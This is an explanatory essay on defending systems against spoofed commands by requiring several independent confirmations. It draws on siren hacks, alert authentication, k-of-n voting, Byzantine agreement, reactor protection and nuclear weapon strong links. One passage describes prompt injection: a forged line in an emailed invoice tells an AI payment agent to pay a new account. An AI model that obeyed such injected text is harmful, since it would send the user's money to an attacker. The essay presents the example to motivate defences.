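# Requiring several independent confirmations before a system acts: a defence against spoofed commands

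## Spoofed commands and why one signal is not enough

Requiring several independent confirmations before a system acts helps protect it against false commands. A single input, however genuine it looks, cannot trigger the action by itself. Versions of this rule govern the release of nuclear weapons, the shutdown of industrial plants and large bank payments, and biologists have found something close to it in living cells. Designers of AI agents (language models that act through software tools) have begun to adopt it.

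A spoofed command is a false signal or message that someone has made to look like a genuine instruction or a genuine reason to act. For example, someone who wants to empty an office building can forge an evacuation order from the management or hold a match under a smoke detector. Either can empty the building, even though the second method involves no forged order.

Spoofing differs from the older problem of parts that break because an attacker has a goal and chooses how to pursue it. The computer scientist Fred Schneider (2007), in a draft chapter for a security textbook, attributed component failures to natural events, such as thunderstorms and stray alpha particles striking chips, whose rates nobody controls. An engineer can measure how often a sensor fails and provide for it. Past failure rates are little help in predicting what a spoofer will do, because he studies the whole system first,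 picks the route that is easiest to forge, and sends his message when a wrong action will do most harm or when the person who might notice has gone off shift.

Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* calls an ordinary unreliable machine Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will. It calls a network controlled by an enemy Satan's computer, whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Surveys of banks and utility meters had shown that most real attackers exploited blunders in design and management rather than attacking the ciphers. In one prepayment system for electricity, customers bought tokens that carried credit to their home meters. The designers protected the amount of credit on the token but forgot to protect the tariff code, so anyone who could produce a token with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per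 kilowatt-hour could keep a meter running almost for ever. Random damage to tokens would hardly ever have produced that result, but a thief had to find the flaw only once.

### The Dallas sirens, April 2017

At 11:42 p.m. on Friday, April 7, 2017, all 156 outdoor warning sirens in Dallas, Texas, began to sound, although there was no tornado. Staff had deactivated the whole network by 1:17 a.m., according to the City of Dallas' *Update on Dallas sirens* (2017), a press release issued the next day. The City of Dallas (2017) reported in a council paper, which dates the event to April 8, that the intruder's repeated activation messages countered every attempt to silence the sirens short of disconnecting them all. The sirens ran through about 15 cycles of 90 seconds, the head of the city's emergency office said in Campus Safety's *Lack of Encryption Causes Dallas Emergency Siren Hack*.

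Officials first called the event a "system malfunction" and then, on the Saturday, a hack, as KERA's *Hacking Blamed for Late Night Emergency Sirens in Dallas* (2017) reported. Callers to the 911 emergency line had meanwhile waited up to six minutes. By Monday the city had established that the weakness was in the radio system and that nobody had broken into a computer. Someone had set off the sirens by broadcasting a few tones, according to CBS News' *Lack Of Encryption Blamed For False Dallas Emergency Sirens* (2017). A city spokeswoman admitted that staff had not set the system to use an encrypted signal, so anyone with a suitable transmitter and the right tones could sound the sirens. A single radio signal, with no evidence of where it came from, was enough to activate the city's 156 sirens.

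The city added encryption over the weekend, and the council paper proposed up to $100,000 for further repairs. Warning systems elsewhere remained vulnerable. A hacker set off the sirens shared by the suburbs of DeSoto and Lancaster two years after the Dallas attack, according to Smart Cities Dive. StateScoop's *Tornado sirens in Dallas suburbs deactivated after being hacked and set off* reported that these sirens used similar technology and that the weather was mild and overcast at 2:30 that morning. In late 2025, attackers took over poorly secured equipment at American radio stations and broadcast emergency alert tones and an offensive song. Successful attacks have continued into 2026, according to *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order by the FCC, the US communications regulator.

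### Authentication and corroboration

The obvious fix for Dallas is authentication, which means proof of who sent a message. News reports spoke more loosely of encryption, which hides what a message contains. The siren system needed a way to tell the city's transmitter from a stranger's, and encryption alone may not provide one. If nothing in an encrypted signal marks its date, an eavesdropper may be able to record it and play it back later without understanding it. Anderson and Needham warned designers about this, writing that encryption "is not synonymous with security".

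The usual tool for authentication is the digital signature. The sender's software reduces the message to a short fingerprint and transforms it with a private key, a secret number that only the sender holds. Any receiver with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed this exact message. The FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026) describes a gap in the American rules. Broadcasters must reject an alert delivered over the internet if its signature is invalid, but they may transmit one that has no signature, so a forger does better to leave the signature off than to fake it. In June 2026 the FCC proposed making broadcasters reject unsigned internet alerts too, with a last round of comments due by September 29.

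Signing causes few problems on a fast connection. Of the 20,682 broadcasters and other distributors that took part in a nationwide test in 2023, only 23 reported trouble with the signature. Signing is harder on the older network, where stations pick up alerts from one another as audible tones and pass them on. An advisory council told the FCC that sending a signature with a 2048-bit key twice would add 8.6 seconds to handling such an alert, and the delay would probably grow with every station in the chain.

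Even a perfect signature proves only who sent a message. On January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency falsely warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis's (2018) testimony to a Senate committee, describes how it happened. A supervisor started a drill by playing a recording that included the word "exercise" three times but also the sentence "This is not a drill". The officer responsible for issuing alerts believed the attack was real and sent the live warning. Most stations and the four nationwide mobile carriers in the state relayed it within seconds, and the system's design gave them no discretion to question it. Almost 40 minutes passed before a correction went out through the same channels.

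The Hawaii alert involved no attacker. An authorised officer sent it from the proper desk, so a check on the sender would have found nothing wrong. But like the victim of a deception, the officer received a false reason to act and issued a genuine order. An attacker can aim for the same result by misleading the person who holds the key instead of stealing it.

Catching an error of that kind requires corroboration, which is support from a channel that does not depend on the first. McGinnis testified that a second warning officer's sign-off would have prevented the false alert, because the first officer was the only one who thought the event was real. Her reasoning holds only because the others had formed their own view of the drill, since a colleague who knew only what the first officer told him would have signed too.

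Weather data could also have corroborated the command to the suburban sirens. A controller that also required a storm warning or a radar reading would not have sounded them on a mild, overcast night. But it might also have failed to sound them during a chemical leak, and the Dallas council paper describes the city's sirens as a primary warning for all types of hazards. The choice of corroborating channel therefore limits which real emergencies the system can respond to. Authentication is still necessary, because if any passer-by can forge the second input as easily as the first, requiring both adds only a little work for an attacker.

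### A dam gate with three inputs

Suppose a dam has a gate that, when open, sends a large volume of water down a valley where people live. The gate opens only if the control room orders it, the upstream gauge reads high, and an operator on site agrees. Each of these three signals is a confirmation, meaning that it supports taking the action. The route by which a confirmation reaches the system is called a channel.

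Suppose an attacker imitates the control room, as someone imitated the Dallas emergency office, and sends the order to open the gate on a dry afternoon. The gate stays shut because the gauge reads low and the operator sees no reason to open it. An attacker who tampers with the gauge instead also fails, because no order has come from the control room.

The rule works like this only if the inputs are independent, meaning here that no one party can fake two of them. The dam's wiring may undermine this independence without anybody noticing. If the gauge sends its reading through the control room's computers, someone who breaks into them can fake both the order and the high-water reading. If the operator also decides by looking at a screen fed by those computers, the intruder may control all three inputs. An operator who walks out and looks at the river restores a separate channel. Everything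 that one party or one break-in can alter forms a single control domain, and several inputs inside it give no more protection than one against whoever controls it. Accidents can also link channels, as when one power cut disables two of them.

The inputs are also interrelated. They concern the same river at the same hour, and the order makes sense only if the water is high, so a gauge reading can contradict it. Passwords typed by three managers cannot contradict one another, even if the managers are fully independent. Comparing one channel's report with another's is sometimes called cross-validation, but it is unrelated to the statistical method of testing a model on data held out from its training.

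Anderson and Needham describe a British bank whose cash machines did not check that a PIN belonged to the account being used. The bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that the machines could work while the mainframe was busy overnight. The machine compared the PIN the customer typed with the one on the strip, but nothing tied that PIN to the account number beside it. A criminal with a card encoder put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and drew money from the other person's account. The PIN and the account number were both genuine, but the machine had no way to detect that they did not belong together.

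A spoofer can exploit interrelated inputs by waiting for heavy rain. When the river really is high, the gauge reading will support opening the gate without any tampering, and an operator who sees the water may well agree, so the spoofer only has to forge the order. The rule still limits him to days when opening the gate is at least plausible, but opening it too early, with people still on the banks below, could kill them.

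The standard form of such a rule is k-of-n, which means the system acts only if at least k of its n channels confirm. The dam gate has n = 3 and k = 3. If f is the number of channels an attacker controls, he needs f = 3 to open the gate on a dry day. If the designers relaxed the rule to any two of three, f = 2 would be enough, and a forged order together with a deceived operator would open the gate while the river was low. A low gauge reading would no longer keep the gate shut, because the rule would count confirmations without distinguishing between channels.

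A false action occurs when the system acts but should not, and a missed action occurs when it should act but does not. Raising k makes false actions harder for an attacker to cause, but missed actions easier. If a gate needs all three confirmations to open, a single jammed gauge can keep it shut until water overflows the dam. Schneider's chapter makes the same distinction in general terms, between integrity, which forbids a bad thing, and availability, which requires a good one. He adds that a system that does nothing keeps every secret; similarly, a gate that is welded shut never opens when it should not.

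If the system does not receive the required confirmations, it abstains, which means that it declines to act and then waits, falls back to a safe state or asks a person. For many machines, the safe state is "off". A dam has no equivalent safe state during a flood, so if the system waits too long, it fails to act when it should.

### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as sending payments or running code. It reads the user's request and whatever else the task requires, such as emails, web pages and files, all as text. Prompt injection is text that someone places in this material so that the model treats it as an instruction. Suppose a company's agent pays its invoices, and one emailed invoice includes a line stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should pay a new account at once. That line contains both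 the order to pay and the reason for it. Developers train models to give such text less weight than the user's words, but a model may still follow it. Checking the email's sender helps only partly, because an attacker may have broken into the supplier's real account, or the supplier may have unknowingly forwarded a document that someone else altered.

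## How requiring agreement differs from redundancy

A company might tell its invoice agent to look for a supplier's new bank account in two more places, such as the supplier's website and a reply from its accounts office. The payment is safer if the agent waits until all three sources show the new account, because a forger then has to plant it in all three. But if the agent pays as soon as any one source shows the account, the extra sources give the forger two more places to plant it.

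Redundancy means having spare channels or parts that keep a function working when some of them fail. A hospital with three generators has redundancy if any one of them can power the operating theatres. A system that pays when any one of three sources confirms is redundant in the same way. Both follow a 1-of-3 rule, and the spares guard against a missed action. A 3-of-3 rule can use the same three channels, but any one of them can then block the action, so the extra channels guard against a false action instead.

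Redundancy can help an attacker, as it does when someone keeps several copies of a secret key. Shamir (1979) wrote in *How to Share a Secret* that the most secure place for a key is a single, well-guarded location, but that a computer breakdown or a sudden death could then make it inaccessible. Keeping copies in several places guards against that loss but makes theft easier, because a thief needs only one copy.

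### Chance errors under three rules

Suppose each of three channels confirms with probability p = 0.01 when there is no reason to act, and fails to confirm with probability q = 0.05 when there is one. Suppose also that their errors are statistically independent, so one channel's mistake makes another's no more likely.

A 1-of-3 system avoids a false action only if none of the three channels errs, which has probability (1 − p)³ = 0.970299, so it acts falsely with probability of about 0.0297. A 3-of-3 system acts falsely only if all three channels err, which has probability p³ = 0.000001. A 2-of-3 system acts falsely if exactly two channels err, which can happen in three ways with probability p²(1 − p) each, or if all three do. The total probability is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000298.

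The order reverses for missed actions. A 1-of-3 system misses an action only if all three channels fail to confirm, with probability q³ = 0.000125. A 3-of-3 system misses if even one fails, with probability 1 − (1 − q)³ = 0.1426. A 2-of-3 system misses if two or three fail, with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 0.00725.

| Rule | False action | Missed action |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 0.01 | 0.05 |
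| 1-of-3 | 0.0297 | 0.000125 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.000298 | 0.00725 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.000001 | 0.1426 |

The same reasoning works for any n and k. The system acts falsely if at least k channels err, and it misses if at least n − k + 1 fail to confirm, since that leaves fewer than k. If C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i channels out of n, then:

P(false action) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

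P(missed action) = Σ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = n − k + 1 to n

Compared with a single channel, the 1-of-3 rule makes false actions about three times as likely, and the 3-of-3 rule makes missed actions nearly three times as likely. The 2-of-3 rule makes false actions about 34 times less likely than a single channel does, and missed actions about 7 times less likely. It combines agreement with some redundancy, because two channels can still trigger the action if the third fails.

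Engineers who design automatic shutdown systems for industrial plants write these rules as 1oo2, 2oo2 or 2oo3, where "oo" stands for "out of". According to a safety consultancy's paper, Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), the choice depends on the level of safety the plant needs and how often it can tolerate a spurious trip (a shutdown without cause). With the error rates above, a system that needs both of two sensors to confirm would act falsely with probability 0.0001 and fail to act when it should with probability 0.0975. Adding a third sensor while still requiring only two confirmations roughly triples the false actions but cuts the missed ones by a factor of 13.

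These probabilities apply each time the system decides, and it may need to do nothing far more often than it needs to act. A controller that takes a fresh reading every hour has 8,760 chances a year to act falsely, while a real emergency might come once in ten years. If errors were independent from hour to hour, a 2-of-3 rule would produce two or three false actions a year, and a 3-of-3 rule about one a century.

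### Counting channels against an attacker

An attacker who controls a channel can make it confirm or stay silent at will, so the figures of 0.01 and 0.05 no longer apply to that channel. The useful measure is then how many channels he needs to control.

Under a k-of-n rule, the attacker needs k channels to forge an action. To block one he must silence n − k + 1, because if he silences only n − k, the remaining k can still trigger the action. With three channels and a 1-of-3 rule, he needs one channel to forge an action and all three to block one. Under 2-of-3 he needs two for either. Under 3-of-3 he needs all three to forge an action but only one to block it, so any single channel can keep the dam gate shut. The two counts always add up to n + 1, so a designer with a fixed number of channels can make forging harder only by making blocking easier.

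Suppose the attacker controls up to f channels and the designer wants to prevent both forging and blocking. To prevent forging, k must be at least f + 1. To prevent blocking, n − k + 1 must also be at least f + 1, so n must be at least k + f. Substituting the smallest permitted k gives n ≥ 2f + 1. The system needs three channels to withstand an attacker who controls one, and five to withstand one who controls two. With exactly 2f + 1 channels, k must be f + 1, a bare majority.

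Shamir arrived at the same balance for secret keys. His method splits a key into n pieces so that any k of them rebuild it, while k − 1 pieces reveal nothing. If n = 2k − 1, the owner can lose k − 1 pieces and still recover the key, and a thief who sees k − 1 of the remaining pieces learns nothing. Shamir began with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. The cabinet can still be opened when five scientists are absent, but five disloyal scientists cannot open it by themselves. He also warned that requiring everyone's consent can stop a group from acting, since each member then has a veto.

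These counts assume that the channels the attacker can't reach report correctly. If those channels sometimes err, capturing even one channel helps him. Under a 2-of-3 rule, he then needs only one of the other two to confirm falsely, which has probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. That is 67 times the risk from chance alone, and he can try again if nobody notices the first attempt. Under a 3-of-3 rule, he needs both of the others to confirm falsely, which has probability 0.0001.

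### Votes on a value, and parties who may lie to one another

Often the system must choose a value, such as an account number or a water level, as well as decide whether to act. Suppose that n channels each report a value, that an attacker controls at most f of them, and that all the others report the true one. The true value receives at least n − f votes, and no false value can receive more than f. The true value is therefore certain to win if n − f is greater than f, which again means n ≥ 2f + 1. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine majority bound. A Byzantine fault is one in which the faulty part may behave in any way, including sending different reports to different receivers.

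The bound depends on authentication, because the receiver must know which channel sent each report and count each channel only once. In one test simulated by Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, an attacker controlled one of two sources and used it to issue two separate records with the same wrong value. The software approved that value when it gave each record its own vote, but abstained when it allowed only one vote per control domain.

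A vote among 2f + 1 channels works if a single controller receives every report. The problem is harder when several parties must all reach the same decision and can only learn what the others heard by asking them. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates this with a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

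Three generals cannot solve this problem if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant reports being told to retreat. If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant must attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have sent two different orders. The first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who receives an order to retreat must retreat, whatever the first one tells him. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

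The problem can be solved with four generals if at most one is disloyal. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he knows about, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the commander's order and one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three orders and make the same choice.

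A group of generals needs at least 3f + 1 members to cope with f traitors. Lamport and colleagues proved this by contradiction. If some method worked for a group of 3f, three generals could each simulate f of its members and so solve the problem for three generals with one traitor, which is impossible.

The 3f + 1 bound holds when a traitor can misreport what someone else told him. Signed messages prevent this if nobody can forge a loyal general's signature. A commander who sends two different orders has signed both, so the lieutenants can compare them and see that he is a traitor. Three generals can then tolerate one traitor, and the signed method works with any number of traitors, as long as a general can tell when an expected message hasn't arrived.

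The dam would face this problem if two computers each controlled a separate gate and both gates had to move together. A faulty gauge could send one computer a high reading and the other a low one. Connecting both computers to the gauge by the same wire would not rule this out, because, as Lamport and colleagues pointed out, a weak signal may look like a 0 to one receiver and a 1 to another. Even a perfect solution would only ensure that both computers used the same reading, which could still be wrong, so the dam would still need 2f + 1 gauges to be sure of the water level.

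### Always right, or never wrong

A system needs more channels if it must return the right value every time than if it may sometimes return none. Pandey and colleagues define two guarantees. A system has exact-value tolerance if it returns the true value no matter what an attacker does with the f control domains he has corrupted. It has safety with abstention if, under the same conditions, it returns either the true value or none. The second guarantee is weaker because the attacker can still stop the action, and they warn that confusing the two exaggerates how much protection a system offers.

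Unanimity provides the second guarantee with only f + 1 channels. If all the channels report the same value and at least one is honest, that value must be true. An attacker would have to corrupt every channel to get a false value accepted, but could force an abstention by corrupting just one. Exact-value tolerance requires 2f + 1 channels, as in the majority vote.

| Channels the attacker controls (f) | Never wrong, may abstain (f + 1) | Always the right value (2f + 1) | Consensus through unsigned messages (3f + 1) |
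|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

Suppose three sources list a supplier's bank account, and two show account A while the third shows account B. If an attacker could have corrupted at most one source, A must be correct, because B could be correct only if two sources were false. If the attacker could have corrupted two, the source showing B may be the only correct one, so the system has to withhold payment. If all three sources showed A, the system could safely pay even with two possibly corrupted, because a false A would require three corrupt sources.

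Pandey and colleagues prove a general version of this. A system that must never act wrongly may act only when exactly one answer fits the reports, given the number of corrupt domains it allows for. If two answers fit, either could be the true one, so acting on either could be wrong. A designer who wants fewer abstentions must therefore find more channels or assume a weaker attacker.

They also simulated 4,000 attacks for each combination of n and f, including attacks in which all the corrupt channels sent the same false value. The software never accepted a wrong value as long as at least one channel was honest, but it returned the right value in every trial only when n was at least 2f + 1. These results match the proof, but they cannot show that a real attacker will control as few channels as the designer assumed.

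Unanimity is safe only if the designer fixes the list of required sources in advance. If the system accepted agreement among whichever sources reported, an attacker could block the genuine ones and the system would act on his alone. When the researchers removed the list of required sources from their payment checker, this kind of attack succeeded every time.

### Two out of four in nuclear reactors

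A reactor's protection system has to shut the reactor down when something is wrong, but operators do not want one faulty sensor to cause an unnecessary shutdown. In American reactors built to Westinghouse designs, the system cuts power to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods, so the rods fall into the core. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Trip System (RTS) Instrumentation* (2004), three or four channels measure a quantity such as pressure, and each compares its reading with a preset limit. A reading beyond the limit counts as a vote for shutdown.

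If only the protection system uses the measurement, a 2-of-3 rule is generally enough. If one channel fails and never votes for a shutdown, both of the others must do so, and the rule becomes 2-of-2. If the failed channel always votes for a shutdown, only one more vote is needed, and the rule becomes 1-of-2. An attacker who controlled one channel could choose either failure.

If the reactor's ordinary control system also uses the measurement, the usual rule is 2-of-4, because one faulty sensor can create the danger and also fail to detect it. Suppose a sensor wrongly shows a low water level. The control system adds water, and the real level climbs towards its upper limit. The faulty sensor still shows a low level, so it does not vote for a shutdown. If a second sensor has also failed, a 2-of-3 system would have only one working channel left and could not shut the reactor down, while a 2-of-4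 system would still have two. A single stuck channel cannot cause a shutdown either, so one failure, in the NRC's words, "will neither cause nor prevent the protection function actuation".

An attacker would need two channels to force a shutdown under this rule and three to prevent one, so the design favours shutting down. With the error rates used earlier, which are illustrative and not from real reactors, 2-of-4 gives a false-action probability of 0.000592 and a missed-action probability of 0.000481. Compared with 2-of-3, false shutdowns are twice as likely, but missed ones are 15 times less likely.

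The fourth channel is also useful during maintenance. Some plants test a channel while it is voting for shutdown. This leaves a 1-of-3 rule for the others, so a single false reading can stop the reactor. According to Curtiss-Wright's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Testing* (2023), a sales document for test equipment, many plants now bypass the channel instead, which leaves a 2-of-3 rule. The company says the NRC permits this for a limited time because the extra risk is very small.

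The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a common arrangement called "one out of two taken twice", in which four sensors are split into two pairs and a shutdown requires a vote from at least one sensor in each pair. Two sensors can still force a shutdown if they belong to different pairs. But an attacker can prevent a shutdown by silencing both sensors in one pair, whereas the 2-of-4 rule would require silencing three. With the same illustrative error rates, the probability of a missed shutdown rises to about 0.005.

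The Westinghouse design also uses plain redundancy. The sensors send their votes to two sets of logic circuits in separate cabinets, and either set can shut the reactor down by itself. The system also shuts the reactor down if the power fails, because shutdown is the safe state. Someone who could cut the power to both cabinets could therefore stop the reactor without forging any sensor readings.

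All of this arithmetic depends on the channels failing independently. In a common-cause failure, one event makes several channels wrong at once. The NRC warns that such a failure can disable a safety function or trigger it unnecessarily.

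## Commands that count only in the right combination and order

A k-of-n rule accepts any k of its n confirmations, which is why a low gauge reading could not keep the dam gate shut under the 2-of-3 rule. A stricter rule can also require the inputs to arrive in a fixed order, at certain intervals or in a certain mixture. Someone forging the command then has to reproduce that pattern as well as the inputs.

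Suppose a lock receives 24 signals, each of type A or type B, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. If the lock opens whenever at least twelve of the signals are As, 58% of the sequences will open it. If it requires exactly twelve As and twelve Bs in any order, 2,704,156 sequences will open it, or 16%. If it requires one particular sequence, only that sequence will open it. The lock receives the same number of signals through the same wire in all three cases, so the extra protection comes entirely from the combination and order it requires.

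American engineers put this last kind of lock into nuclear weapons after a series of accidents showed how easily a crash could produce a signal that looked like a simple command.

### How accidents imitated commands

In early American nuclear weapons, crews kept the nuclear material separate from the weapon until shortly before use. From the late 1950s, weapons came fully assembled, and switches had to keep electrical energy away from the parts that could set them off. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes two types of switch. One closed when a small motor received 28 volts from the aircraft. The other closed when it sensed the acceleration or air pressure of a deliberate drop. A loose wire in a crash could supply the 28 volts, and a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft descends much like one the crew releases.

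On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb's parachute opened. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, according to Weaver. A single switch, still set to "safe", stopped the firing signal from reaching the explosives. On other flights, shorted wires or human error had already left switches of that type in the wrong position.

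The four mechanisms worked roughly like a 4-of-4 rule, but a common-cause failure defeated three of them.

Engineers had tried to calculate such risks by assuming, for instance, that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit. Plummer and Greenwood write in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* that some of these assumptions had no technical basis and were grossly misleading. A new safety group at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the weapons' safety systems, tested the parts and found that circuit boards could melt and short to other places, and that wires on opposite sides of a warhead could touch.

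In 1968 the Defense Department set a limit of one in a million on the probability that an accident would cause a nuclear detonation. Past accidents were too few to show that a weapon met this limit. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with a risk of up to about 9% per accident.

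### The unique signal

Sandia's engineers began work in the early 1970s on what became the unique signal. As Spray and Cooper (1992) explain in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, a weapon's critical parts sit behind a barrier that keeps energy out. A rugged mechanical switch called a strong link forms part of the barrier and lets energy through only after receiving a fixed sequence of events.

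The strong link receives two kinds of event, A and B, which might be a short and a long pulse of current, or a push and a pull on a stiff cable. It receives them one at a time and typically compares each with a pattern of steel teeth. The right event for that position advances the mechanism one step, while the wrong one locks it in its safe position, where no later signal can move it. Any other input has no effect.

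Spray and Cooper compare this to a maze in which every junction offers two paths and nobody can turn back. A single wrong turn ends the attempt. For a strong link that allows only one attempt, the published sequence length is 24 events. A source that chose each event by tossing a fair coin would have a 1 in 16,777,216 chance of producing the right sequence.

Some weapons needed a lock that the crew could reset, which weakens the protection because a fault can then generate one sequence after another. Spray and Cooper assume that an electrical fault might go uncorrected for 30 days. If each attempt took ten seconds (an illustrative figure), the fault could make 259,200 attempts, with about a 1.5% chance of producing the correct 24-event sequence. One resettable design used 47 events. With random events and the same number of attempts, the chance falls to about two in a billion.

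### Why accidents are not random

The figure of one in 17 million assumes that A and B are equally likely and that each event is independent of the one before. Damaged equipment may not meet these assumptions, because the layout of its cables, the materials in its circuit boards and the programs in its computers all make some responses more likely than others. Nobody can work out these tendencies for every possible crash, but Spray and Cooper warn that "unknown and unknowable in no way implies random".

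They illustrate the danger with a sequence of 23 As followed by one B. A fair coin would produce it about once in 17 million attempts, like any other sequence of that length. But if damage makes each event an A with probability 23/24, the probability of the sequence rises to (23/24)²³ × (1/24), or about one in 64.

More generally, if a sequence contains A a times and B b times, and a source produces A with probability p, the chance of a match is pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ. This is greatest when p equals the share of As in the sequence. For a sequence with twelve of each, a match is therefore most likely when p is one half, and any bias in the damaged equipment makes it less likely. A source that produced A 90% of the time would match the sequence with a probability of about three in ten trillion.

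Equal numbers are not enough, however. A sequence that simply alternates between A and B has twelve of each, but a live wire swinging between two contacts could produce it without a mistake. Designers therefore also balance the pairs, so that A follows A about as often as B does, and likewise after a B. A sequence of 24 events contains 23 consecutive pairs, which allows six of each kind except for one that occurs five times. By Spray and Cooper's formula, even the most dangerous source whose next event depends only on the previous one would match such a sequence about once in eight million attempts. (The formula ignores the chance of getting the first event right.)

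A source with a longer memory might still do better, and the mathematics of balancing offers no protection against it. The designers therefore rely on rules drawn from experience. For example, no more than four events of the same kind may occur in a row, and the sequence must not repeat itself or read the same in both directions. Spray and Cooper say that the length of 24 is partly a matter of judgement. It allows for unnoticed weaknesses that could make a match 100 to 1,000 times more likely. Even with a thousandfold increase, the probability of a random match would be about one in 17,000, lower than the one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 that the designers allow for the failure of a whole safety subsystem.

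### Why the events must travel separately

These calculations hold only if an accident has to produce the events one by one. If a computer on the aircraft stored the whole sequence and sent it when it received a single command, a stray signal would need to imitate only that command, and the other 23 choices would add no protection. Spray and Cooper therefore require each event to travel separately. The equipment between the operator and the strong link must not store any part of the sequence, and it must handle every event in the same way, without counting them. To check this, they suggest asking what would have to change if the designers chose a different sequence. Any part of the route that would need changing contains information about the sequence and breaks the rule.

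Convenience can undermine the design. In one existing control system, operators entered a 47-event sequence with eight keystrokes, which equipment closer to the weapon expanded into the full sequence. There are about 141 trillion possible sequences of 47 events, but only 4.3 billion ways to press eight keys on a sixteen-key pad, or 32,768 times fewer. The expansion also filtered out many wrong sequences that would otherwise have reached the strong link and locked it. Equipment that cleans up faulty input can therefore make a false action more likely.

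If designers follow the rules, the equipment along the route does not have to behave predictably in a fire. It can garble events, lose them or add false ones, and the strong link will still almost certainly lock. Only the strong link and the signal source need such careful engineering. Spray and Cooper recommend keeping the sequence on a separate object, such as a plug-in memory or card, which the operator inserts only when someone intends to use the weapon.

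### Separate signals for intent and flight

A bomb's own sensors cannot detect whether somebody meant to drop it. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, presents the unique signal as the solution because it unambiguously indicates human intent. American weapons typically contain two strong links, which respond to different sequences. The operator supplies the first sequence directly. Equipment generates or releases the second in response to the weapon's motion after launch or release.

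Energy must pass through both links in turn, so opening one has no effect while the other is shut. If a bomb falls from a damaged aircraft, its motion may resemble a real attack, but nobody has sent the intent signal. If someone sends the intent signal by mistake while the weapon is on the ground, the flight signal is missing. In proper use, the flight signal also depends on an earlier step, since the flight begins only after a person launches or releases the weapon. Spray and Cooper insist that every safety subsystem, including those that respond to the environment, trace back to a human action.

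The two sequences have to differ, because otherwise one stray connection could carry the sequence from one link to the other and open both. Designers also avoid long stretches that match between the two sequences, either as written or with A and B swapped in one of them, because crossed wires could cause that swap.

The two links usually also work by different mechanisms. Weaver explains that two subsystems that each fail in one accident in a thousand will both fail in only one in a million if their failures are independent, which is harder to achieve as the design grows more complex. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that lack of space has sometimes kept designers from separating the two links as fully as they wanted.

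No barrier can survive every fire, so designers include a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails well before the strong links do. In a jet-fuel fire, for instance, a capacitor made of materials with a low melting point stops working while the barrier is still intact. The weapon then can't detonate even if the barrier later gives way.

All these safeguards make missed actions more likely. Weaver writes that when Sandia's engineers proposed adding motion sensors to missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that another switch would reduce reliability. A sequence that allows only one attempt has the same drawback. If each of 24 events had a one-in-a-thousand chance (again illustrative) of being received incorrectly, the strong link would lock up on about 2.4% of genuine attempts.

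### A pattern that need not be secret

The sequence that opens a strong link is usually fixed and unclassified, because keeping it secret would not make a crash or a fire less likely to produce it. Spray and Cooper say that the safeguards where the operator enters the signal are meant to stop only a "friendly fiddler", a crew member who might set off the signal through carelessness or curiosity, and not a determined adversary.

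An adversary who knows the sequence and can reach the input could send all 24 events in the right order. The events travel along one route, so they belong to one control domain and count as a single channel against him. Keeping him out requires a separate lock with a secret code. Donnell lists security and use control (measures against deliberate unauthorised use) as separate requirements from safety. The coded lock can't replace the strong link, because a secret code wouldn't help if a fire melted the lock and closed its contacts.

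### Parasites that forge chemical signals

Living cells also respond to combinations and timing, and some biologists suspect that deception helps to explain why. Many parasites change the behaviour of the animals they infect. Crickets that carry horsehair worms, for example, jump into water, where the adult worm emerges to breed. In *Invisible Designers*, Del Giudice (2019) asked how animals' brains might have evolved to resist such manipulation and sorted the possible defences into four groups.

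| Defence | Example | How parasites might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to the brain | A barrier between the blood and the brain | Cross the barrier at a weak spot |
| Make manipulation costly | Signals that need a large dose, or a toxic chemical | Make the host produce the chemical |
| Make signals more complex | Combinations of chemicals, or timed pulses | Produce a more complex imitation |
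| Make behaviour more robust | Spare pathways and corrective feedback | Attack a process on which many pathways depend |

Redundancy is in the last group, separate from signal complexity, because spare pathways help an animal cope with disruption but do not make a false signal harder to produce.

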